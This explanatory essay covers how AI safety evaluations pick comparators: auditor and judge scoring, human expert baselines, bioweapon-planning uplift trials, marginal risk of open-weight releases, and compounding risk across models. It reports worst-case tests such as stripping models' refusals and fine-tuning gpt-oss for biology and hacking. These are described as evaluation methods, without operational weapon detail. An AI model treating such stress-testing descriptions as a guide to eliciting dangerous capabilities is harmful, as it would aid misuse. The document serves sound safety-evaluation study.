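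Official guidance could make developers' comparisons easier to check. In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests leading models, published draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests. Encarnación and colleagues argue that such tests usually rely on API access, one response per prompt and a simple accuracy score, and that safety tests should also cover the chat product, repeated runs and search. Under a common reporting standard, like CONSORT for drug trials, developers would disclose their test settings but still choose which rival models to compare against.

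For many uses, no accepted safety test exists. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, take the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing between models for a service in Norwegian. In their method, one AI model (the auditor) plays the user in a set of risky conversations, and another (the judge) rates each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. For N conversations with ratings s:

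- Score = 100 × (sum of s) / 4N
- Critical rate = share of conversations with s = 0

The second figure is necessary because an average can hide severe failures. Suppose one model gets a 3 in all eight conversations, and another gets a 4 in six and a 0 in two. Both score 75, but the second fails badly in a quarter of its conversations.

Gautam and colleagues had no correct answers to check the method against, so they tested it in three other ways. First, they compared normal models with copies whose ability to refuse had been removed. The normal models almost always scored higher in the main configuration. Second, they varied the model under test, the auditor and the judge, and found that the model under test influenced the score most. Third, they repeated the runs. For normal models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run result, while an average of nine runs was within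 a point.

They also found that judges often disagreed about absolute scores but mostly agreed on which conversations were critical failures. Much of that disagreement cancels out when the same judge rates both models. Changing the auditor can alter the measured difference between two models, so a comparison needs the same auditor throughout. Small models made poor judges. The smallest rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or acceptable, compared with about 10% for the better local models.

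These checks show that the method responds to real differences between models, but not that a high score means a model is safe to use. Gautam and colleagues ran them on only eight Norwegian scenarios, and an agency would still need its own experts to decide which risks matter. When they used the method to compare two models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and on how they measured risk. They therefore recommend that testers publish the scores, critical rates and margins of error together, and name the auditor and judge, instead of giving only a ranking.

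## People, the internet and released models as baselines

Testers cannot tell from a ranking of models whether the best one is too dangerous to release, however carefully they match the settings. For the most serious harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, developers therefore also use other comparators, including human experts who take the same test as the model (a human baseline), people who have the internet but no model, and models that anyone can already obtain.

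Riddell gained from a weak comparator, but model developers usually benefit from a strong one. People who already do well without a model have little to gain from it, which helps a developer that wants to show its model adds little danger.

### Scores of human experts

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a test on solving problems in virology laboratories. Experts averaged 22.1%, even though the questions were within their own specialities, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic used that average as a threshold of concern in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. But its older Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the threshold, so the comparison with experts no longer helped to distinguish between models. The same has happened on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, where, according to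 the research group Epoch AI, models scored below experts in early 2023 but have since clearly overtaken them.

The meaning of an expert score depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It cites a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues on two faults in published human baselines. Some developers describe a model as "above human average" without making clear which humans they mean, and many baselines come from too few people to be reliable.

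Participants' time and pay also affect a human baseline. In the sample report that accompanies the standard, 15 experts with doctorates have eight hours for the test and earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for a high score. They average 62% (confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%). A model that scored 70% would beat that average, but its score falls within the interval, so experts in general might do just as well. If the same people had been unpaid and hurried, they might have averaged 45%, and the model would have looked far better than them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. The same mistake would help a company advertise its model's abilities.

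The baseline group's level of expertise also changes the result. For a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic collected answers from people with general science degrees, degrees in the field or doctorates in it. It set its threshold at matching or beating the doctorate holders on at least 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. A comparison with the general science graduates would probably have given a higher count. Anthropic considered the count of 17 unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

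Beating experts on a written test also does not show that a model can help a beginner. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but, as METR (2026) points out, it remained unclear whether a novice could use such help to do laboratory work they otherwise could not.

### People with the internet but no model

In uplift studies, researchers give one group the internet and a model, give a control group the internet alone, and compare the results. Anthropic uses the internet as the baseline because, in its view, a model's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. Such studies were still rare in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic.

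In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms and removed the safeguards from the models they used. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, but every participant made critical errors.

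Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that threshold to rule out danger and introduced stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The uplift depends heavily on the control group. Anthropic gives that group's score as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points describe the uncertainty in the average, the true control score could be from 12% to 38%. Opus 4's uplift would then be between 1.7 and 5.3, even if its own score were exact. A control score of 25% also limits the uplift to 4, because nobody can score more than 100%. No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial. A more skilled control group would have lowered the limit further.

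Writing a plan is also much easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Its 153 participants came from the Boston area and had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, for an hourly wage and a completion bonus. They worked without instruction on tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus.

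Four of the 77 people with models completed three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without. The relative success rate was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The study was planned around success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% with models. At the control group's actual rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis of all the tasks pooled together estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but the interval still included no effect.

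*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology questions and reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. However, the accompanying interval is for an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
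| Anthropic's written plan, with Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Computer-based study, one coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Computer-based study, long virology task | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |
| Laboratory trial, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Laboratory trial, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank the studies, but the table shows two ways a control group can hide uplift. If the control group does well, there is little room for improvement. In the laboratory trial, more than half the control group grew cells successfully, so even a perfect model could have raised the success rate only 1.8-fold. The internet-only group also did surprisingly well in Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. If hardly anyone succeeds, as with the three core tasks, the trial has too few successes to measure uplift precisely.

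Developers stood to benefit if the laboratory trial found no uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of its two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither controlled the trial's design. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These precautions make bias in the results less likely, but they do not make up for the low success rates.

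Amazon has been more explicit than most about whom it recruits. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum level of participant expertise for each type of weapon and a minimum for every type except nuclear. Biology participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the field. Limits like these let readers judge whether a small uplift might be due to an unusually skilled control group.

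Amazon's study had three groups. One planned an attack with only a search engine, one planned with the model, and the third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, one of four types, although experts sometimes rated model-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction.

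The first two groups provide a fair test of starting a plan with the model. The test of revising a plan with it is weaker because nobody revised one without it. A second day of work might have improved the plans anyway, so this comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's before-and-after crash rates. Letting half of the control group return for a second day without the model would have solved the problem.

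*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds another useful comparator, the model working alone. If the model scores 60% by itself and people using it also score 60%, they may be copying its answers. If they score 80%, human judgement is raising the score, and a test of the model alone would understate the danger.

### Whether the control group may use older models

All these control groups used the internet without AI, a condition that is becoming artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block both chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now display. For many people, the easiest alternative to access in place of a new model is an older one.

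Anthropic's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. In an earlier round, the uplift from Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 by Deloitte's updated grading. Dividing Opus 4's uplift by Sonnet 3.7's gives a rough estimate of what Opus 4 adds for people who already have the older model.

| What the control group has | Estimated uplift with Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 2.53 |
| Internet and Sonnet 3.7 | 1.65 |
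| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 1.49 |

The last two figures are approximate because Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 at a different time and used an early, probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Even so, Opus 4 would have been well below the 2.8 threshold if the control group had used Sonnet 3.7. The threshold makes sense only with a fixed control group. If two successive models each had an uplift of 2.5 over the one before, both would pass, but together they would increase success more than sixfold.

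Anthropic says it measures success relative to a fixed baseline, "tools available in 2023". The total therefore includes the gains from earlier models, but the baseline is increasingly difficult to recreate because websites and search engines have changed since 2023.

Other developers' definitions are less clear. Gupta and colleagues define uplift relative to publicly available tools, which would now include many AI models, but their control group had only a traditional search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds for dangerous capabilities don't specify whether people in the baseline have AI assistance. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run these trials, and shifting user baselines were among the difficulties they described.

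Control groups may also use AI without permission, which makes the new model look less dangerous. If a fifth of Anthropic's control group had secretly used Opus 4 and scored 63%, the group's average would have risen from 25% to 32.6%, and the measured uplift would have fallen to a factor of 1.9. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

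A trial with three groups would avoid having to choose between the two baselines. The first group would have internet access without AI, the second would also have the best models already available, and the third would have the new model as well. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much AI has raised the danger in total, and comparing it with the second would show how much the new release adds. However, the second difference is likely to be small, so measuring it would require many more participants and make the trial more expensive.

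### Marginal risk and models already released

A new model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools. Marginal risk matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot take the model back.

OpenAI assessed marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results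 contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The comparison with o3 links gpt-oss to a fixed level of danger, while the one with open-weight models estimates what the release would change. Both favoured release here, but if the open-weight models had already been above the "High" level, the second comparison alone could have justified releasing a model that was dangerous by OpenAI's own standard.

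There is a good case for considering marginal risk. Keeping gpt-oss private would not have removed other open-weight models from people's computers. If a new model adds no danger, withholding it deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits without making anyone safer. A test that ignores existing tools could also overstate a model's risk by counting information that is already in a library.

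But the comparison uses the existing danger as its baseline, so it can show that a release makes little difference without showing that the resulting level of risk is acceptable. A new model can also be as capable as its rivals but pose a different risk, since it may be cheaper, easier to run or better known. As in comparisons between a developer's own models, a weaker test setup for either side distorts the result.

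Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards in similar circumstances, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

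The clauses are understandable, because a company that refuses to adjust may lose customers to a less careful rival without reducing the danger. But they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can be slightly safer than a bad comparator and still much less safe than before.

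### How small increases add up

Danger can compound from release to release, just as failure rates can. If each new model may be a fraction m more dangerous than the last, then after n steps the danger can have grown by a factor of

(1 + m)ⁿ.

If each release may raise the chance of success by 10% relative to the release before it, five releases can raise it by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). A malicious novice who started with a 2% chance would then have a 3.2% chance, although no single release raised it by more than 0.3 percentage points. To keep the total increase to 10%, each release would have to raise the chance by less than about 1.9% in relative terms, which is far too small for any of the uplift trials above to detect.

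Changes in models' dangerous knowledge are unlikely to cancel out over successive releases, because developers are trying to make each model more capable. The increases can also add up across companies. Five developers could each release a model slightly more capable than the previous developer's, and each could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

Anthropic's "creative biology" test shows how comparing a model with its predecessor can hide a high absolute score. The test covers unusual knowledge that might be useful for engineering biological agents. It had no human baseline, but the SecureBio researchers who wrote it expected experts to score about 10%. Sonnet 3.7 scored 41% and Opus 4 scored 45%, both about four times that estimate. Anthropic treated the similar scores as only weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more dangerous than Sonnet 3.7. It acknowledged that such reasoning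 could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

Medical devices provide a precedent. In the United States, a manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Many such devices reach patients without a clinical trial, and each can become the predicate for another. The oldest predicates may never have had a safety review, because they were on sale before the current law took effect in 1976.

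DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip, which had a metal ball moving inside a metal cup, reached the US market through a chain of equivalence claims. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced that chain through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each claim compared one device with an earlier one, and none required a trial of the finished hip in patients. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide.

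AI developers are better placed than device makers to compare a new product with the first in a series as well as the most recent, because they can rerun an old model in an afternoon, whereas a faulty hip implant may take years to fail. However, they have to choose to make the earlier comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparing new models with increasingly capable ones obscures a worrying absolute level of ability. They generally prefer human experts as a baseline, partly because human performance changes less over time.

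Once every model has passed a human baseline, that baseline cannot stop the accepted score from rising with each new model. The developer then needs harder tasks or a fixed limit from another source. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking independent experts to agree on scores that would be cause for concern. These limits would depend on judgement, but new models would not automatically raise them.

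### Rules for documenting a baseline

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point. To get full marks for a human baseline, a developer must report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them;
- their scores, with margins of error, and any differences between their test and the model's;
- how much time they had and typically used, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well.

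A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, including its main uncertainties. If its model is not among the most advanced, it can use a stronger model as the comparator, but the warning about ratcheting applies to this choice. The developer's own report must include all this information, even if someone else has already published it. The developer can keep sensitive details private if an independent body sees them and confirms this.

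Like CONSORT in medicine, STREAM covers how a test is reported and not how good it is, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a badly chosen baseline. Its criteria are also written for tests of models, with only preliminary guidance for uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for uplift studies in which researchers state the people, the type of access, the effect, the comparator and the period. In that template, the laboratory trial's main result would read roughly as follows: among 153 novices, access to mid-2025 models changed the rate of completing the core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with an internet without AI, over eight weeks. Readers could then see that the result did not apply to a newer model or a more skilled group.

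Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can avoid some requirements, including outside testing for a given risk, if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment and had its risks judged acceptable. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Companies will usually find it easiest to use one of their own models, because they rarely know this much about a rival's.

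The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. And it must have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The company has to allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it does not know about the reference model.

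These conditions are stricter than the test of equivalence for the metal hip, because a reference model released after the code must have passed a full assessment of its own. The exception for models already on the market is weaker, and resembles the one for medical devices sold before 1976. The code also lets companies ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If a company can use each newly approved model as the next reference, those increases could still add up. Keeping the original reference in every later comparison would prevent that.
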